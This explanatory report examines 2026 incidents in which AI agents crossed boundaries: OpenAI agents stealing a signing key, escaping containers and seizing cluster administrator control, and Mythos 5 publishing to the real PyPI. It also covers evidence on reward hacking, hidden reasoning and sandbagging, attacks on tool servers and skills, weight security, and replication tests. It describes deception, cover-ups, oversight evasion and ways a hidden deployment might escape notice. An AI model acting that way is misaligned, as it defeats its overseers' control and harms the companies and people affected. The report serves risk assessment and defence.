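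There is good evidence that reward hacking is a cause of boundary-crossing in general. UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations a week before it discovered its own incident. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in the sandbox scenario. The only model to repeat the simulated Hugging Face attack was the one that researchers had trained to reward-hack. The most common form of biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training was the argument that the tests would not check something.

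The explanation fits the PyPI incident less well. Anthropic thinks the intended solution to that exercise may have been to publish a package on a simulated version of PyPI. If so, Mythos 5 found the intended solution but carried it out on the real PyPI. Unlike OpenAI's agents, it was not trying to trick a scorer.

Recklessness fits the widest range of cases. Opus 4.7 did not check its permission, Mythos 5 did not test whether its surroundings were real, and the research model kept going until it happened to recognise a name. The models also responded much more to orders and chances to quit than to evidence of harm.

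Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 supports this explanation too. The company had prepared some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, then released the latter, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake. A later experiment added a broader set of such tasks halfway through training, and the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

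So "by mistake or by choice" is a poor way to divide these cases. Mythos 5 was wrong about where it was, but it had enough evidence to correct that mistake and explained the evidence away. People do this too, and we usually hold them partly responsible for what they then do.

### Whether any case shows a lasting hidden aim

Scheming requires an aim beyond the current task, so dishonesty alone is not enough. Strong evidence would include a model giving up its score to gain or keep access, hiding this from its own developer, or returning to the same project in unrelated tasks. Another sign would be a model turning down a chance to quit without penalty and using the extra time for something its task did not need.

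No published incident shows this. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own four incidents. The AISI agent deceived people and covered up what it had done in order to get its code accepted and solve the challenge. One AISI agent left messages and accounts for others to use, but they were working on the same challenge, so this need not have been the start of a longer project.

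A few of Anthropic's results point weakly the other way. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translations contained signs that it suspected the environment was real. These results suggest that the model may not have been entirely open about its doubts. But the translations can be false, and a model could hide a doubt to finish its task without having a separate plan.

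Models have shown more worrying behaviour in laboratory experiments. Anthropic has published case studies in which models disobeyed a user in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental Anthropic model that had learned to reward-hack in real coding environments. It also hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. If reward hacking can lead to concealment, evidence that the 2026 incidents were only reward hacking is less reassuring.

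The evidence against scheming also depends heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. This could become a bigger problem with newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Astra did this only when instructed, but a scheming model could do it without being told to.

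## Attacks by people on tool servers, plugins and stored credentials

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face largely by using credentials that people had left exposed or had given too much access. By then, criminals had been exploiting the same weaknesses for about a year. Their attacks count as outside compromise because a person chose the target and kept the proceeds, usually passwords, customer records or cryptocurrency. They are still relevant to how far a misaligned model might get, because a stolen token opens the same accounts for a model as for a person.

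Four attacks and one accident from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

### A mail tool that copied every message

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, a large package repository, so that AI agents could send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the developer had copied Postmark's own public code and published it under the same name. The first 15 versions were clean, but the next one sent the developer a hidden copy of every email, including password resets and invoices.

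Users were trusting a familiar name and a very short record of good behaviour. Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily routine, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September.

Nobody knows how many organisations lost mail. ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in total. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each by a different organisation. If those 300 organisations each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, as Koi also assumed, that would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi says it can "only guestimate" the impact. Not every download means a victim, because some come from security firms that scan new packages, as probably happened with Mythos 5's package on PyPI.

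The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch. That prevented new installations, but existing copies would keep forwarding mail until their owners removed them.

### One supplier's tokens and 700 organisations

The sales software company Salesloft offers an AI chat agent called Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held the tokens for those connections. Attackers stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. Google thinks their main purpose was to collect credentials.

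An organisation could have lost its data this way even if it had guarded its own passwords perfectly. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the campaign may have affected.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also accessed email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it told all Drift customers to treat any token stored with Drift as potentially stolen. Revoking the tokens did not disable the passwords and keys in data the attackers had already exported, so each customer had to find and replace those itself.

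### Tool servers that hold many customers' access

Asana, which makes project management software, ran a tool server so that customers' agents could work with their projects. On 4 June 2025 it found a bug that could show one customer's information to another, even if the second customer's agent wasn't trying to get it. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana took the server offline to investigate and that no outside attack had caused the problem. About 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), and the exposed material could include task details, comments and uploaded files.

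An attacker exploited a flaw in a tool server run by Mittwald, a German web host. The server let customers' AI assistants manage their websites, which required it to handle a session token for each customer who used it. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's timeline. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026, spent several days behaving like an ordinary user, and exploited the flaw on 27 October. Mittwald noticed on 4 November.

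By then, the attacker had read the session tokens of the tool server's users and compromised 56 customer projects. Passwords and two-factor authentication gave no protection, because a session token shows that the customer has already logged in. Mittwald switched off the server, revoked all the tokens and brought in outside investigators. The company has found no sign of customer data published online. It believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only published evidence is the timing of log entries, and ordinary scripts can also act quickly.

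A tool server shared by many customers has to isolate them from one another, and it often holds working credentials for all their accounts. One flaw can therefore expose every customer, including those who set up their own agents carefully.

### Add-ons that borrow an agent's logins

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant and extend with "skills" from a marketplace called ClawHub. Skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. SC Media reports that in early 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the number found had risen to at least 1,184 by 5 February, and that they came from twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

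The skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, login keys for other computers and keys to AI services. Publishing them took little effort because ClawHub required little more than a description file and an account over a week old. The published figures count skills rather than victims, so the number of people affected is unknown.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills for malware. This helped, but between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

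Two of the five contained no conventional malware. One instructed agents giving financial advice to recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet so the publisher could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. Virus scanners have little to detect in such skills because the agent itself does the harm, through accounts its owner has already logged into.

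Attackers were still targeting agent software in November. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents appeared on PyPI that month and collected tokens for cloud accounts and automated build systems. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the same month, someone published a malicious extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor.

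### How many tool servers are open

Individual cases show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. The most careful count of open tool servers comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each one the message that starts an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (about 41%) offered their tools to anyone without requiring a credential.

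That figure overstates the danger. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold anything sensitive. One, however, was an internal customer database that a company had mistakenly put online without a login. Any visitor could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The number of open servers worth attacking is probably far below 3,233, but nobody has measured it.

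Other counts range widely. In December 2025, the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers with no access controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had only started looking for them on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from its scanner finding services that were already online. It read each server's list of tools without running any, and found 687 services that listed tools for controlling the underlying computer. At least one of the alarming servers looked like a decoy set up to attract attackers.

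For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested how servers behaved. He or she confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, probed 414 of them and found 68 flaws worth reporting. Of the probed servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to give a program access to an account without giving it the password. That figure doesn't show how many were unprotected, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but only 41% had no protection. Padilla also found that 42% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

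Attackers are also looking for these servers. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined two weeks of logs from one small, ordinary web host and found automated searches for both MCP servers and AI assistant credentials.

### Leaked keys and malicious add-ons

GitGuardian searched public code on GitHub and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from large totals. The count of valid secrets is still fairly solid, because a credential either works or does not. The company partly blames popular setup guides that tell people to put keys directly into these files.

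GitGuardian's figures on old leaks are more worrying for persistence. Of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% a year after that. So about nine in ten of those that lasted until 2025 lasted another year. An intruder with such a credential might keep its access without any clever technique, because nobody is trying to revoke the credential.

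Estimates of how many add-ons are malicious differ by a factor of hundreds. ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the skills in 2,887 flagged cases from several sources with the GitHub projects around them, and only 15 still looked suspicious. This method could miss a malicious skill in a convincing project, but the result suggests that most of the alarms were false.

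Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested skills more directly in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. From 98,380 skills on two online indexes, they selected 4,287 with suspicious patterns and ran them in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials to see whether they would steal them. They reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, about 1 in 630 of the full set. One actor had produced more than half of these, and the indexes removed all 157. Koi's audit of ClawHub found a far higher rate, about 1 in 8, because it covered a single marketplace during a campaign. Such a rate can change within days, so neither figure is much use for estimating the risk of installing a skill today.

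Download totals are an even worse guide, because attackers can inflate them. According to Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool that installed credential-stealing malware reached 244,000 downloads on Hugging Face before its removal. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gives 1.7 million for one family of skills, a figure from the security company Zenity Labs. But the criminals behind the ClawHub campaign inflated their own counts to make their skills look popular.

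### What carries over to a misaligned model

These attacks are not evidence that a model would use such weaknesses for its own ends, but they can still raise estimates of the risk. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model would try to misuse its access, and a 20% chance that an attempt would gain it wider access. The theft of Drift's tokens should not change the first estimate, because criminals would have stolen them regardless of how any model would behave. If the theft reasonably leads that person to raise the second estimate to 60%, the overall chance that the model tries and succeeds rises from 2% to 6%.

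The second estimate is also biased, because companies publish timelines of break-ins that worked, and rarely of ones their controls stopped. We can learn from Mittwald that an attacker can get customers' tokens from a tool server, but not how often attacks on tool servers get that far.

Of the methods human attackers use, exploiting stolen and exposed credentials carries over most directly to agents, as OpenAI's agents showed in July with the tokens they found in a public dataset. Agents can also collect credentials in bulk. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal who used a group of agents to do this. A person set the aim, so the case is evidence only of the agents' ability, but it shows that such thefts don't need a human at every step.

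Broad permissions are also a risk with models, and in some ways matter more for them. A thief has to steal a token before using its excessive permissions, while the online shop's coding agent has its cloud token, and any excessive permissions that come with it, from its first day.

Trust in third-party code is a more mixed case. Models have already tried to exploit it, most seriously when Mythos 5 pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. But in several attacks by people, AI was little more than bait. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes tool servers that posed as cryptocurrency tools and launched their malware before an agent had used them. The same trick would work with other fake software, such as a video game. Such attacks confirm that people install software too readily, but they reveal little about agents.

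### Where a model's position differs

Most of the attackers had to get in from outside. The attacker at Mittwald spent six days preparing, and those behind the ClawHub campaign had to persuade people to install something. A misaligned agent could skip this stage because someone has already given it an account and a reason to use the system. Defences designed to detect outsiders would be poorly suited to catching it, since its requests would come from the expected machine with the expected token.

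Being an insider also has disadvantages for an agent. The shop knows which credentials it issued to its agent and can cancel them in minutes, whereas Drift's customers first had to learn that a supplier had lost theirs. The shop can also record everything the agent writes and does, and few outside attackers are watched that closely. The shop loses some of this advantage once the agent picks up credentials that belong to someone else, because it may not know that those need cancelling.

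Shared tools may also let an agent influence other agents just by leaving text where they will read it, as OpenAI's agents did in their package repository. Conventional malware that spreads by itself, by contrast, usually needs a software flaw or a stolen password for each new machine. Criminals have found a similar route, publishing a skill with instructions for agents to pool cryptocurrency. The skill was meant to coordinate many people's agents, but each owner still had to install it. Agents that share a tool server or repository at work may read one another's messages without anyone installing anything.

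Most of what the attackers stole, however, was not what an escaping model would need. No account of these five cases mentions model weights. The AI service keys that the ClawHub skills stole let a thief use a model on its provider's computers but not copy it, and the provider can cancel the keys. Cloud access keys, which the Drift attackers searched for, would be more useful because they can give access to accounts that rent computers, though the account's owner gets the bill.

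Long-lived malware is also weak evidence that a model could persist. Unit 42 found that some early ClawHub skills installed updaters that kept working after the owner had removed the skill. These updaters were small enough to run unnoticed on an ordinary laptop. A capable model would need far more computing power, so the fact that a criminal can keep malware on thousands of laptops does not mean that a model could run on them.

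Companies' build machines, which automatically assemble and test software, are a target more relevant to the inside argument. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 supply-chain attack and found 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine. Of those machines, 59% were build machines rather than personal workstations. Coding agents increasingly work with build machines and might come across such secrets during ordinary work.

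## How close agents have come to model weights and company computers

The inside argument requires agents to run unmonitored copies of a model on the company's own computers. In the closest published case, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's research systems between 9 and 19 July 2026, partly while others were breaking into Hugging Face. The agents attacking OpenAI gained administrator control of a computing cluster, but no published account describes them reaching model weights or running a hidden copy of a model.

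### Agents inside OpenAI's research systems

On 9 July, an agent tampered with the software that its own test relied on. The test's machines started from software images, which are packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run. OpenAI's package repository cached trusted images, and the agent got it to store a different image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI reports that the agent was trying to load this image on the machine it had to break into, so that it could control the machine and pass the test.

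Later requests for the trusted image could have returned the agent's version, so this was a supply-chain attack inside the company, even though the agent was only trying to pass. OpenAI confirmed that the replacement worked but found no evidence that any other workload ran the agent's version.

On 13 July, agents broke into the repository itself and stole the key it used to sign access tokens. With the key, they made a token that the repository accepted as an administrator's and used it to list the repository's users, groups and permissions.

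The most serious intrusion came on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents in one test run escaped their container and took full control of the host machine, which let them move on to connected systems. In a separate run, agents built on a different internal model found the stolen signing key in a part of the repository's cache that they could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left the key there, along with what was needed to unlock and use it. The new agents created a new administrator token for themselves.

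Agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud that day. They obtained tokens for the service that stores the company's secrets (such as passwords and keys), the service that controls what each cloud account may do, and the platform that automatically builds and tests software. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also set up public connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

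The accounts differ on which agents took over the cluster. OpenAI seems to attribute the takeover to the run with the different model, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* attributes it to the other run.

The agents still seem to have been working on their test. After gaining control of the cluster, they took over parts of the test's equipment and solved one of its challenges within about an hour. This looks more like reward hacking than an attempt to find somewhere to run permanently.

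The reused key matters more for the inside argument than the number of secrets. The earlier agents' access outlasted them because any later agent that found the key could make a new token. OpenAI points out that the agents therefore did not need to keep a program running on the repository. The model that found the key was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. In the inside argument, hidden agents recruit each new model that the company trains, but this model picked up its predecessors' access just by finding what they had left behind, without needing any loyalty to them.

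### Whether the agents reached the weights

OpenAI's report mentions weights only in its account of the clean-up. Staff locked down the research model's weights and moved its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training) to restricted storage. They removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

OpenAI may have done this because it no longer trusted the model, or because it worried that agents had obtained something that could open the files. The report does not give the reason, but it does show that copies of the weights had been kept in ordinary research locations, where they were presumably harder to guard than in restricted storage.

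No access to the weights has been reported, but that does not prove they were safe. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, but it makes no similar statement about weights. It also does not say what most of the 956 secrets could give access to. The researchers from METR and Redwood cannot settle the question because OpenAI left the events of 19 July out of their investigation.

There is some indirect evidence that the agents did not take the weights of an advanced model. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified. Taking the weights would arguably have been worse, although OpenAI might not count it as the same kind of activity. The agents also had no obvious use for the weights, since OpenAI was already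 running many copies of their model and another copy would not have helped them fool a scorer.

So the agents probably never reached the weights. But this conclusion depends more on what they were trying to do than on what OpenAI's defences could have stopped, so it offers much less reassurance about agents that have a reason to look for weights.

### What administrator control leaves out

A cluster administrator can start programs on the cluster, read much of what it stores and change its settings. To use this access for a hidden deployment, the agents would also have needed a model, processors that could run it, and a way to evade the people and programs that monitor how the company uses those processors.

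Usually, only a model's tools run inside its sandbox. The model itself runs on other machines, which hold the weights, and the harness passes text between the two. OpenAI describes the environment that its agents attacked as one where they could use a browser, run code and install software. An agent with full control of such an environment can do a great deal, but that control alone does not give it a copy of the model.

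Large models also need accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI, and usually several at once. Ordinary cloud machines would run a frontier model far too slowly to be useful. Accelerators are expensive and researchers compete for them, so a company has good reasons to track who uses them even if it never thinks about rogue models.

That record-keeping would be more likely to expose a hidden deployment if it were detailed. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, and 2% of them are idle or stuck on failed jobs at any moment. A hidden deployment using 100 accelerators would be a twentieth the size of this waste, so nobody would notice it in the total. It would be much easier to find if every job needed a named owner to confirm its purpose, because nobody would recognise the hidden job.

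The agents would also have had to get past security monitoring. They read the sensor credentials on 19 July, but OpenAI does not report that they used them to interfere with its monitoring. The same monitoring tool had already raised an alarm more than two and a half hours before they read the credentials.

However, an agent could start more agents without opening a weight file. Employees at AI companies send work to internal models through services that already hold the weights, and an agent with permission to use such a service could do the same. Cotra thought the agents that gained administrator access may have had this permission, but OpenAI's report does not establish whether they did.

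If agents can start other agents in this way, the main protection is ensuring that nobody can run an internal model without monitoring. Companies sometimes fail to do this even when no model is trying to evade them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August, lists the company's disclosures, including an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Redwood's definition of a rogue deployment includes cases where employees skip safety steps, so this instance could qualify even if the agents behaved well. It may have been closer to a rogue deployment than anything OpenAI has described, although there was much less sign of hostile behaviour.

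Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a possible remedy, controls the company is building to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it now requires. These controls should also make it harder for an agent acting through an employee's account to deliberately run such agents.

### How developers protect weights

The simplest protection is to store weights away from the systems where agents work, so that an agent that takes over its sandbox's cluster finds none there. Encryption adds a second barrier because a stolen file is useless without the key, which the company can keep in another system with its own list of authorised users. But encryption mainly protects stored copies, because the machines that run a model normally have to decrypt its weights to use them.

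Companies can also reduce the number of accounts that can reach the weights. Anthropic reports that, in a security effort that began in April, it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. An account with standing access can open these systems at any time, without asking for permission each time. The automated accounts matter especially here because software may use them without anyone noticing. Anthropic also made its internal services verify one another's identity, so an intruder that controls one service cannot simply pose as another.

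Limits on how fast data can leave a network help protect model weights because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, sending it out would take about 22 hours, which gives security staff most of a day to notice a steady transfer and stop it. At 10 gigabits a second, it would take about 13 minutes and could finish before anyone had read the alert.

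In July, the agents downloaded a 731 MB file from a Hugging Face user's account. A download that size takes about a minute at 100 megabits a second. A terabyte is nearly 1,400 times as large, so the July download is weak evidence that agents could have taken a frontier model's weights unnoticed.

A limit on outbound data does little good unless it covers every route out of the network and agents can't change it. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents got out through the shared package repository. On 19 July, they also changed some of the cloud's network connections.

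OpenAI has since begun to restrict its research systems to a small set of approved destinations, with separate controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster. It has also added detection for unusually large transfers and controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. These measures address the weaknesses that agents exploited in July, but neither company's announcement includes results from outsiders who tried to defeat them.

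Anthropic says it now has to worry about its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" as well as thieves getting in. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the summer's incidents, it searched transcripts of its recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case where a model had broken out of a sandbox to reach something outside. Models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but without compromising any outside system. The search relied on automated monitors, and Anthropic's July review had missed an incident, so this search could also have missed a rare escape.

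Sandboxes will probably become less reliable as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it did this against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a category that requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

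After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It now uses classifiers that read a model's reasoning and actions and can automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less inclined to misuse its abilities. Researchers gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym in a simulated environment, with decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside projects more often than Sol, which suggests that the improvement may not extend to every situation. OpenAI also writes that safeguards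 such as monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

### Anthropic's assessments of its own models

Anthropic has published the most detailed assessments of whether a model could misuse its access inside an AI company. The assessments cover whether a model that the company uses heavily could tamper with company systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. They also include unintended side effects of misaligned actions, but not honest mistakes.

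Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview and considers six ways loss of control might happen. Two are external and internal rogue deployment. In the other four, which are subtler, a model might do poor work across a wide range of safety research, undermine particular safety projects, leave hidden weaknesses in code for a later model to use, or poison a later model's training data. None of these four requires the model to steal its weights or start a second copy of itself.

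Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that the model would try something harmful and the chance that an attempt would succeed. Tests of the model's behaviour and checks on its training mainly inform the first estimate, while monitoring and security inform the second. But both estimates would be too low for a model that was good at hiding its aims, because that skill would help it pass the behavioural tests and avoid the monitors.

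According to the April update, Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the six actions that Anthropic was worried about. The company concluded that limited access alone could not rule out any of them. OpenAI's agents later showed why when they used permission to install software to get administrator accounts.

Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

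Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its models have risen as the models have improved. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The April update rated it very low but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The ratings are given in words rather than numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the increase was.

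The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere but that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations, but only somewhat likely to prevent one from misalignment that is pervasive and unnoticed.

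This makes the case weakest for a model that consistently hides what it wants, which is the kind of model the inside argument is mainly about. Anthropic's low rating for that kind of model depends mainly on none existing yet. The company acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that these abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise its tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is little help in determining whether Claude is hiding something.

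### METR's review and the limits of low capability

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but they had less confidence in the company's reasons. They based their conclusion mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

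They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the company's security. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any text, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. Their criticisms make it less likely that the veto softened the result much.

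If the risk is low because of what models cannot yet do, a better model might be enough to raise it, even if the company makes no new mistakes. Good weight security, by contrast, can keep the risk low despite some improvement in models' abilities, as long as the defences keep up.

It is also unclear how long this reassurance will last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had access to far more private data and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold does not measure whether a model could steal weights or hide from monitors. But if models are speeding up AI research, more capable successors will arrive sooner, and Anthropic will have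 less time to replace a safety argument based on its models' weaknesses with one based on its own defences.

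## Whether a copy could keep itself running outside

OpenAI's agents probably never reached their model's weights in July, so they never faced the later steps of an escape, in which a copy must find computers, pay for or steal them, and then keep them. Researchers have tested these abilities in laboratories, and by 2026 some models could break into a machine, install a working copy of a model on it, and have that copy attack the next machine. But every experiment removed some of the obstacles an escaped model would face, and the obstacles removed varied between experiments.

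### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining money or computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing copies on other computers, and keeping them running. In one task, a model has to open an account with a cloud provider and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In others, it has to copy weights past security measures of varying strength, or set up a copy of itself that can set up another. The tests ran in a sandbox, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible.

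AISI tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 groups, but only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions of the tasks. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93^10). It makes sense for tasks that a model can retry without consequences, but less sense for stealing weights, where a failed attempt may alert the guards.

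Every model failed the identity check. Banks and other financial companies must verify their customers' identities, so the task was to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card that would get past a simple checking system. Models often tried to draw the card from basic shapes. AISI concluded that models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human help, but it expected scores to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the test. Models also struggled to get past more realistic protection for weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

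Models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than lack of ability. They sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skipped parts that seemed unethical.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on those same evaluations. The 11 evaluations cover all four abilities, so the improvement is not limited to the early steps. Models were still better at obtaining money and computers than at installing copies and keeping access. AISI gives these later results by ability rather than by task, so they don't show whether the identity check still stopped every model.

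The 60% is an average over separate, simplified tasks that no model had to complete in sequence. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. It designed the tests mainly to provide reassurance, since a model that cannot do the separate tasks probably cannot replicate. A model might still pass every task and fail to combine them. Those results are now more than a year old, and the newer evidence comes from experiments that made models carry out several steps in a row.

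### Copies on computers already within reach

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a March 2025 paper by researchers at Fudan University, makes the much stronger claim that 11 of 32 AI systems could already copy themselves, including some whose models could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). However, the researchers told the systems to replicate, and the systems copied themselves onto a device they could already access.

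*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two replication studies it reviewed point in opposite directions. But those studies, the Fudan claim and RepliBench, do not really contradict each other, because the Fudan systems only had to install themselves on a machine that was ready for them. A model could do this well and still be unable to pass an identity check, steal protected weights or keep its access. The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so its rating does not reflect what later models can do.

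A different question is whether an agent will copy itself to keep running while something shuts it down. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a service on a cluster, with instructions to keep it available. Meanwhile, an automated process kept reducing the number of running instances. To succeed, an agent had to notice this and set up a separate deployment that the process would not cut back.

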